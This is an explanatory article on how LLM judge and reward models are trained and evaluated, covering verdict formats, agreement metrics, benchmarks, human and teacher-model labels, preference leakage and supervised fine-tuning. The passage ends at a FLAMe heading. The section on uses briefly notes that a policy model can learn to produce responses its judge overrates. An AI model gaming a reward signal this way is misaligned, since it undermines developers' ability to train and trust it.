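# How judge models are trained: human verdicts, rubrics, constitutions and reinforcement learning

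## What a judge model does and how its quality is measured

A judge model is a language model that assesses the outputs of other models. It reads a question and one or more responses, then returns a verdict, such as which response is better, a score of 7 out of 9, or a finding that a response breaks a rule. Developers use judge models because much of what language models write (advice, summaries, stories, explanations) has no answer key, and human readers are too slow and expensive to check all of it. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a prompt, while others have had further training for the task.

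### What goes in and what comes out

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the most common kind of judging as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

A judge model compares two responses to a question and gives a verdict, "A" or "B". The model that produced the responses is called the generator. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes what this changes. An answer-only judge draws its verdict as a single token from a probability distribution that depends on the question and the two responses. A reasoning judge's verdict also depends on the reasoning it has written, so redoing a sum or tracing a line of code can change the outcome.

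Three formats cover most judging:

- Pairwise judging picks the better of two responses. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", response A is "Canberra", response B is "Sydney", and the verdict is "A".
- Pointwise judging scores one response alone. The judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a whole number from 0 to 9, so "Canberra" might earn a 9 and "Canberra, the country's largest city" a 4.
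- Yes/no judging settles one question about one response. "Does this response recommend a dose of a prescription drug?" "Yes."

Pairwise judging is the most common format, and Singh and colleagues cite work that finds it less noisy than scoring and closer to human preferences. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. For example, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled output with others sampled for the same input, might sample eight responses to a question. Pointwise judging needs only eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues mainly used pointwise scoring for this reason.

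*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a strict order of criteria for deciding which response is better. The first is whether the response addresses the question, the second is whether it is correct, and the last is style. In the paper's example question about the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" ranks above the true but irrelevant "1+1=2".

All of these judges are generative, meaning that they produce their verdict as text. A scalar reward model produces no text, only one number r for a question and a response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard link between those numbers and preferences, the Bradley–Terry formula:

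P(R₁ beats R₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that the first response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is 73% for scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and also for 12.0 and 11.0. Training raises the score r of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The resulting model is quick to run but doesn't explain why a response scored badly. A generative judge can also produce graded scores. If it puts 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, a developer can use the expected score, 7.4. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts current systems into prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models. The last are trained judges that write out an assessment before they choose.

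### Three uses

Evaluation is the most familiar use of judge models. A developer with two versions of a chatbot runs both on the same questions and counts how often the judge picks each version's answer as the better one.

When a judge is used to train a model, its verdict serves as the reward. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy model more likely to write responses like those that scored high. A judge's mistakes do more harm here because the policy model can learn to produce the responses that the judge overrates.

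Judges also check a model's conduct against rules, either after the fact or as a guardrail on a running product. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes using either a general model with the policy in its prompt or a small model fine-tuned on safety data. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) compares such systems on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.4%, while the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 87.3% and 96.0%.

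### Why train a judge when prompting works

Prompting a general model to act as a judge is a strong baseline, and it has become stronger. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general models as judges in March and April 2026, using only prompts. On JudgeBench, a set of hard factual and logical comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its built-in reasoning switched off matched the correct label 96.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.6% of the time. Changing a prompted judge's criteria also requires only a new prompt.

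Cost is the usual argument for training a smaller model instead, but it is weaker than it looks, at least where a cheap general model judges well enough. The longest training runs of Liu and colleagues had 1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024, so the judge scored at least 1.2 million responses. At 1,000 input tokens each, scoring them would cost about $6,100 with Claude Opus 4.6 at its April 2026 list price ($5 per million tokens) and about $180 with the open model gpt-oss-120b ($0.15), excluding any charge for written reasoning.

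A judge used in reinforcement learning needs to be fast because the policy model cannot learn from a response until the judge has scored it. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy model and another four just to run the reasoning judge, although their reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters. A frontier-sized judge on the same hardware would slow every training step.

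Training a judge also gives control over its criteria, including standards that are easier to show than to write down, such as which of two short stories a community of readers will like. Raychev and colleagues took their gold labels (the verdicts treated as correct) from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter judge matched those labels on 60.0% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. After reinforcement learning, it matched 83.2%. The test stories came from the same source as the training stories, so the gain is evidence that a small model can learn a particular taste, but not that it became a better critic in general. Kalra and Tang warn that trained judges tend to overfit their training data, a problem that judges which are only prompted don't have.

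The last reason is bias, of which three kinds recur.

Order bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for "A" was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Rerunning the judge does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 because it repeated the same position-based choices.

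Length bias is a preference for longer responses regardless of their content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a scalar reward model. A correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48, and the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it false, scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one. The problem may have shrunk. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between length difference and verdict stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though the tests used a single prompt and a single set of questions.

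Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It is easy to confuse with another weakness, a model's difficulty in spotting its own errors. Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. It scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. Self-preference cannot explain the drop, because both responses in each pair had the same author.

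Training can counteract all three biases, for example by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Singh and colleagues report that fine-tuned judges have generally been more robust to common biases than prompted ones, but a given judge's biases still have to be measured to tell whether training reduced them.

### Accuracy, consistent accuracy and agreement beyond chance

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Consistent accuracy, the stricter measure Singh and colleagues use, is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both presentation orders.

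Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses twice, once in each order. It picks the gold response 80 times in the first order and 78 times in the second, and gets 70 pairs right both times. Its accuracy is (80 + 78) / 200 = 79%, and its consistent accuracy is 70 / 100 = 70%. Of the other 30 pairs, the verdict changed with the order in 18, and the judge was wrong both times in 12. Only the 18 are evidence of a problem with order.

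A judge that always answers "A" is right in exactly one of the two presentations of each pair, so it gets 50% accuracy and 0% consistent accuracy. A judge that tosses a fresh coin at every presentation also gets 50% accuracy, but about 25% consistent accuracy, because it has to be right both times. Tan and colleagues count inconsistent verdicts as wrong, yet they describe most of the fine-tuned judges they tested in 2024 as below a random baseline of 50%. Compared with fresh coin tosses, JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about chance and Auto-J's 36.6% is above it. The choice of protocol also changes the same model's score. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o got 66.7% when Norman and colleagues scored one verdict per pair, and at best 56.6% when Tan and colleagues required consistency, though the prompts also differed.

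Neither measure copes well with lopsided labels. Suppose people mark 95 of 100 responses "safe" and 5 "unsafe", and a judge answers "safe" every time. Its accuracy is 95% and it has detected nothing. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the definition:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement actually observed between the judge and the gold labels. Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if one pooled all the labels, from both sides, and paired them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the safety example Dₒ is 5%. The pool holds 195 "safe" and 5 "unsafe" labels, so random pairs disagree 4.9% of the time, and alpha comes to −0.02. Applied to the pairwise judges above, the three measures look like this:

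| Judge | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, if it answers "A" and "B" about equally often | 79% | 70% | about 0.58 |
| Always "A" | 50% | 0% | −0.33 |
| Fresh coin toss each time | 50% | about 25% | about 0 |

Alpha also works for scores, because the user can choose how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances, a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 2 against an 8 counts as 36. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha to other agreement measures because it is flexible in this way, tolerates missing data and works with any number of raters. But when nearly every label is the same, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement.

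Many studies use a closely related measure, Cohen's kappa, equal to (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is observed agreement and pₑ is agreement expected by chance. One dataset in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) shows 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies 51% agreement by chance. Norman and colleagues report a much wider gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, an older set of human preferences, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that rate would give a kappa of 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the remaining difference, since the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

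### Three benchmarks and where their gold labels come from

JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues took questions with checkable answers from existing exams and contests, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Automatic checkers decided which responses were correct. GPT-4o-mini then checked them again, and the researchers dropped responses on which the two methods disagreed, mostly correct answers that had failed the automatic check because of formatting. Because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, a judge gets few clues from differences in style about which one is correct.

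RM-Bench tests whether style sways a judge's verdict. It has 1,327 items in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct responses, injected factual errors to make the wrong ones, and had people verify both. They used unit tests to label the code responses and known answers to label the mathematics ones. In the safety items, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers one that only sounds harmful. Every response comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per item. In the hardest three, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024 a leading scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward, got 46.6% of those right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

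RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Outside the Ties domain the judge must find the one right response among four, so guessing yields 25%. Malik and colleagues made the gold labels differently in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Programs that test a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
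| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote over sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual writing and checking, with AI help |

The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. Factuality prompts make up a quarter of the total, and their labels call for some caution because they rest on the agreement of two language models, with only spot checks by people. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those models is therefore marked correct.

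Training methods differ mainly in what they give the judge besides the label. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human verdicts trains the judge to reproduce a person's decision. Rejection sampling collects several written judgments per question and trains only on those that reach the gold label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the incorrect judgments, making the correct judgment in each pair more likely relative to the incorrect one. Reinforcement learning lets the judge reason in its own way and rewards correct verdicts. Training on rationales adds the short reasons annotators wrote for their verdicts. Rubric training teaches the judge to apply a list of criteria for one task or prompt. Training on a constitution teaches it to apply general principles across prompts.

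## Obtaining verdicts to train on

All of these methods need gold labels. A developer can pay people for them, get them from a stronger model (the teacher model), or use questions whose answers a program can check. People can judge any kind of quality, but they are expensive and often disagree. A teacher model costs a fraction of a cent per verdict, but the judge model learns its mistakes. Labels based on checkable answers have the fewest errors, but they only measure correctness.

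### How people produce a label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and used a pool of 17 models to generate two responses to each. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for prompts in the 13 languages other than English.

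Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could mark a pair as having no valid response. They also explained their choice in a sentence or two, and some training methods use these explanations. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The guidelines required them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset gives a judge model no direct training in those areas.

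To turn several verdicts into one label, Wang and colleagues dropped any pair that an annotator had marked invalid and kept the three verdicts closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, so the label is "the first response is better". The label doesn't record that two of the five annotators preferred the other response.

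Wang and colleagues credit this filtering for part of the dataset's agreement, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 (the weighting penalises large gaps more than small ones). The figure describes how consistent the remaining verdicts are, and two annotators picked at random would agree less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that its three annotators agreed on 91% to 97% of items, but only after discussing the ones they had disputed, and it warns that this is not independent reliability.

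### How much people agree

Agreement is much lower when nobody has filtered or discussed the verdicts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses from dementia-care dialogues, and their Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.52. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

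People also contradict their own earlier verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". A graded scale is therefore useful even if the judge will only answer "A" or "B", because it shows which labels are more reliable.

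Better instructions help annotators agree. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether a set of how-to steps contained a critical failure, meaning one that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. In the pilots, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. Many annotators flagged every departure from the reference steps, and others missed plain failures in fluent text. The researchers rewrote the annotator training around five examples of critical failures and six of harmless differences, added a qualification test and picked the three people who did best. Alpha rose to 0.593, though some of the increase must come from the selection. Agreement also depends on the question, since alpha was 0.307 when the same annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred.

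### What human labels cost

Chang and colleagues paid their annotators $28 an hour on average, and about $3,600 in total, for three verdicts on each of 200 examples. If the total leaves out the pilots, that is $18 per example, or $6 per verdict. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

Choosing which items people label can reduce the number of labels needed, at least for testing a judge. Metric Match draws 20 random subsets of the test items and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each one. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. This method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection.

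Hiring cheaper annotators may not save anything. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, using 20 texts from each. The models' average agreement with the human coders (alpha) was 0.329, and the crowd workers' was 0.199. Both are low, but a developer who can afford only untrained crowd workers would probably do better with a model. Developers can also save money by reusing verdicts from older projects, as the developers of the FLAMe judges did.

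### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, and the test labels, which have two possible values, are wrong 20% of the time, independently of the judge's mistakes. The judge matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

So a judge with 90% accuracy scores 74%. For a judge with accuracy a and labels with error rate e, the general formula is:

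measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 80%, and improving a judge's true accuracy from 90% to 95% raises its measured score from 74% to 77%.

An error rate of 20% is plausible. Two independent verdicts that are each right 80% of the time agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices at that same rate. (The sample is small, and some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons.) Taking the majority verdict of three such annotators lowers the error rate to 10.4%, and the majority of five lowers it to 5.8%.

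All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. If the judge is still 90% accurate and the labels 80%, but every mistake by the judge falls on a pair where the label is also wrong, measured agreement rises to 90%. A judge that has learned the labellers' habits can therefore score higher than an equally accurate judge that has not.

Random labeling errors do less harm in training. If a judge gets 1 point for matching the label and 20% of labels are wrong at random, the right verdict scores 0.8 points on average and the wrong one 0.2. The right verdict still scores higher, so the noise mostly means that the judge needs more data. Systematic errors don't average out. If annotators tend to choose the longer response, more labels from them will teach the judge to favor longer responses too.

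### Disagreement that is not error

Verdicts often differ for reasons other than error, although the arithmetic above treats one as correct and the other as a slip. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (an ambiguous text), the task (unclear instructions) and the annotators, who have different preferences and backgrounds and also make errors. It separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

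*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines response pairs that annotators disagreed about in two preference datasets. Some disagreements were about layout or personal taste. Others arose because the responses suited users with different backgrounds or goals. For example, if someone asks for an explanation of inflation and one response suits a schoolchild while the other uses equations, annotators could reasonably choose either unless the prompt says who is asking. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

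A single gold label doesn't show how much people disagreed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) instead uses the whole distribution of human labels as the target. If people divide 60/30/10 over three labels, a judge that picks the 10% label is further from human opinion than one that picks the 30% label, but both count as equally wrong in a test with one gold label. Some training methods can use the split directly. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60/40 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, so a scalar reward model can learn that one response is only slightly preferred.

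Most developers simply discard contested pairs, as Wang and colleagues did. This removes annotators' mistakes along with real differences of opinion. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports that a model judge matched the most common human label much more often where the annotators agreed, so dropping contested items from a test also raises a judge's score even though the judge hasn't changed.

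### Verdicts from a teacher model

How2Judge, which Chang and colleagues released in February 2026, gives yes/no verdicts on how-to procedures. It reads a goal, a list of resources, a reference procedure and a model's attempt, and decides whether the attempt contains a critical failure. One explanation of how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment failed because it didn't mention that the co-owners have 30 days to respond.

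The researchers built the judge in four steps:

1. They tested possible teachers on the 200 examples that people had labelled. GPT-5 did best, matching the human majority on 83.0%. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.
2. They collected about 73,000 GPT-5 annotations of procedures from 14 models, ranging from half-trained models with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5 itself. GPT-5 judged every example twice, and they kept only those where its two verdicts matched.
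3. They removed any overlap with the 200 human-labelled examples.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, on the result for three epochs (passes through the data).

How2Judge agreed with its teacher, GPT-5, on 90.5% of the 200 examples. It agreed with the human majority on 80.5%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5, but that gap is only five examples, too few to show that How2Judge is worse. The percentages also imply that the two models differed on 19 examples. The human majority agreed with GPT-5 on 12 of those and with How2Judge on 7, so How2Judge's departures from its teacher were not all mistakes.

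GPT-5 judged 7,000 examples for about $15, or 0.2 cents each, while a single human verdict in the same project cost several dollars. The researchers still needed human labels to find out whether GPT-5's verdicts were worth copying. With GPT-5's labels alone, they could have measured only how well their judge copied GPT-5.

Running the teacher twice removes verdicts that change between runs, but not mistakes that the teacher makes every time. Adding more teachers helps less than their number suggests. Li, Yu and Li had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors overlapped so much that, by one measure, the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The study also tested how well the spread of the panel's labels matched the spread of human labels. The panel did about as well as a random sample of 2.3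 to 3.8 human labels per question would, and the projected gain from adding more models without limit was slight.

Teacher labels can also come with legal limits. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of datasets labelled by GPT-4.

### Preference leakage

A teacher model can also pass on its biases to a judge trained on its verdicts. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the term for a judge's tendency to overrate models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.

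In their main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of responses and had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two copies. For each copy, they took the win rate given by the model that wrote its training responses, subtracted the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy, and divided by that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two results, expressed as a percentage. If each judge gives the copy trained on its own responses a 60% win rate and the other copy 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

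The actual score was 23.6%, averaged over two benchmarks, and it fell as the relationship grew more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, the score was −0.1% for Mistral-7B and 1.7% for Qwen-2.5-14B.

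Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, paraphrasing the responses to remove stylistic habits cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. When asked to recognise their own students' text, the judges did little better than chance, and often worse, so this test is not a safeguard. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

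How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's labels and might therefore be lenient towards GPT-5 and its students, but these experiments don't test this directly because nobody in them trained a judge on a teacher's verdicts. One comparison suggests that training on a teacher's verdicts passes on less of the bias than training on its full responses. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between responses written by other models and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Chang and colleagues also looked for favouritism by rescoring models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families with How2Judge and a judge from each family. All four judges ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring, but the absolute scores varied, and the ranking would not reveal a bias too small to change it.

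The best remedy Li and colleagues tried was adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set. This cut their measure of lopsided errors, checked against human verdicts, from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt raised it slightly, to 18.3. A simpler precaution is to avoid teachers from the same family as the models the judge will score.

### Pairs built from checkable answers

If a question has a known answer, a developer can get a label without asking anyone for a verdict. For example, the developer can sample several responses to "What is 17 × 24?" from a model and use a program to compare each final answer with 408. The developer then pairs a response that ends in 408 with one that ends in 398, and the first is the gold label. For code, unit tests check the responses.

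Eight sampled answers, five right and three wrong, give 15 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, while eight right answers give none. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will almost always produce at least one of each in eight tries. A model that is right 95% of the time will do so only about a third of the time, so better models need harder questions. Both responses in a pair should come from the same model, as in JudgeBench, so that the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

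The labels are imperfect because a response can reach 408 through faulty reasoning. A bigger limitation is that the pairs never show the judge two correct responses, one clearer than the other, or two stories, one of them dull. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that objective tasks require a judge to apply a known criterion rigorously, while subjective tasks also require it to decide which criteria matter and how much. Checkable pairs give the judge practice at applying one criterion, correctness, but almost no practice at choosing between several.

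Human labels can have the opposite gap. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, where only correctness counts. On so few pairs, that score is indistinguishable from guessing. The same model scored 94.0% on the easy comparisons in RM-Bench, where the correct response also has the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their code labels with datasets that focus on correctness.

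### Cleaning the data

Careful annotation doesn't guarantee a clean dataset. Before training on HelpSteer3-Preference, Hong and colleagues cleaned it in this order:

1. They removed the multilingual pairs and the ties.
2. They removed duplicates within each split (the training set and the validation set). They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the conversation and both responses, and kept only the first row with each fingerprint. About 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates.
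3. They removed every validation row that also appeared in the training set. This affected about 918 of the 1,553 validation rows that were left, or 59%.

Duplicates within the training set give some comparisons extra weight and make the dataset look larger than it is. Overlap between the training and validation sets is worse because it inflates the validation score. If a judge had memorised the 918 repeated rows and got 75% of the others right, it would score 90%.

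A fingerprint of the whole row catches only exact copies. It misses rows that differ only by an extra space or by the order of the two responses, and questions that appear in both sets with different responses. Comparing only the prompts, after normalizing spacing and capitalization, would catch many of these cases. Putting all rows with the same prompt in the same set would keep the overlap from affecting the validation score.

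## Supervised fine-tuning on human verdicts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to use a gold label, because it trains a language model to write the label itself. Any verdict that can be written as text works, so one training run can combine comparisons, scores and yes/no answers.

### The procedure and the loss

Training a judge this way takes four steps:

1. Write the task instructions. They state what to assess and which answers are allowed. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, followed the instructions that the original annotators had received wherever these survived. Preparing a dataset took them three to four hours.
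2. Turn each label into an input and a target. In one of their examples, the input contains a news article about a London council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture, and a summary that describes the sculpted woman as sitting on a concrete plinth. The instructions ask whether the article supports everything in the summary. The target is "No", followed by a sentence explaining that the article doesn't mention a plinth.
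3. Train on the target tokens. The model reads the whole input, but only its predictions of the target count towards the loss. It therefore learns to give verdicts, not to write news articles or chatbot responses.
4. Select a checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model saved during training. A sensible rule is to measure consistent accuracy on held-out pairs at regular intervals and keep the best copy. The final test then needs different pairs, because the best of several copies partly owes its score to luck.

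The loss in step 3 is the cross-entropy loss, the same one that developers use to train language models in general:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the target. If the gold verdict is the single token "A" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The loss would be 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.303 at 0.1, so it is largest when the model is confident in a wrong verdict.

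If the target also contains a 200-token explanation, the verdict is one of 201 supervised tokens, or 0.5% of the total. Suppose every token starts at a probability of 0.7. Raising the verdict's probability to 0.9 lowers the total loss by 0.25, but raising each explanation token's probability to just 0.701 lowers it by 0.29. The loss may therefore fall only because the model is getting better at imitating the explanations' wording, which is why step 4 uses accuracy to choose the checkpoint.

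### The first fine-tuned judges

Three judge models from 2023 became standard baselines. They were trained largely on verdicts from GPT models because human verdicts were too expensive at that scale, but the training works the same way with either.

*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu et al., 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 300,000 comparisons with verdicts from GPT-3.5. The training set excluded any comparison on which GPT-3.5's verdict changed when the order of the responses was reversed. On 999 human-labelled pairs, where a tie was also a possible verdict, PandaLM-7B matched the human label 59.3% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%. A 70-billion-parameter version reached 66.9%.

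*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Vicuna on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of test pairs after 3,500 training examples and on 83.7% after 100,000. Size mattered more than data here, since the 33-billion-parameter judge reached 85.4% with only 3,500 examples. *JudgeLM* also tested adding training examples with the two answers and their scores swapped. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

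Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced Auto-J, a judge model with 13 billion parameters, in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*. According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), Auto-J's training data covered 58 scenarios, and the model can compare two responses or assess one, writing a critique in either case. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4, meaning that it learned from GPT-4's output.

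### Where to put the verdict

A target can contain the verdict alone, the verdict followed by an explanation, or the explanation followed by the verdict.

Verdict-only targets are the cheapest, and they put the whole training signal on the decision. In one early result, PandaLM-7B scored 47.3% when its targets contained only the verdict, compared with 59.3% when they also contained a reason and a model answer. The verdict-only training run probably failed, which would make it weak evidence about such targets in general. Its score is exactly the share of test pairs in which people preferred the second response (472 of 999), and its precision and F1 scores also fit a judge that chose the second response almost every time.

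JudgeLM writes its verdict first, as a pair of scores, and then its reasons. The reasons can't affect scores the model has already written, but they can still shape the model during training. This order saves time because the user can stop the model after the scores. Judging 5,000 answer pairs on one GPU took 6 hours 40 minutes with reasons and 24 minutes without them.

A judge trained to write its explanation before its scores can work out its answer first. In a comparison with 3,500 training examples, this didn't improve JudgeLM-7B's agreement with GPT-4, which was 75.9% with the scores first and 75.5% with the explanation first. It barely reduced order bias but split it more evenly between the two positions. With the scores first, the verdict followed the position on 26.6% of pairs, 19.8% in favour of the first answer and 6.7% in favour of the second. With the explanation first, the total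 was 25.6%, split 15.1% to 10.6%.

Newer judges often train on a mixture of examples with and without written critiques. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges called FARE, which Salesforce released in October 2025. The researchers removed the critique from 40% of the smaller model's training examples and 60% of the larger one's, so that users could ask for a verdict with or without one. Skipping the critique raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average across five pairwise benchmarks from 66.0% to 69.2%. The 20-billion-parameter judge barely changed on those benchmarks (72.6% to 72.1%), but without reasoning, its score for locating the first mistake in a mathematical solution dropped from 84.4 to 73.3. OpenAI had trained its starting model, gpt-oss-20b, to reason before answering, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this training explains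 the drop. A verdict alone may be enough for choosing between two responses, but whether a judge needs to reason first depends on the task and the starting model.

### The loss for scalar reward models

Developers can also use comparisons to train a scalar reward model. They usually replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and then minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

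L = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier, written in terms of the score gap. A gap of 0.847 gives a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.357, the same loss as for the SFT judge that gave the gold verdict a probability of 0.7.

The two losses match because both are the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, but the models compute that probability differently. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can't have order bias or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An SFT judge reads both responses together, so it can compare them line by line, but its verdict can change with their order and its preferences can be circular.

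The Bradley–Terry loss also needs comparisons, whereas SFT can use other kinds of label. Vu and colleagues point out that most scalar reward models learn one overall preference, while an SFT judge can follow a prompt to assess one aspect, such as safety.

### FLAMe: 5.3 million human judgments

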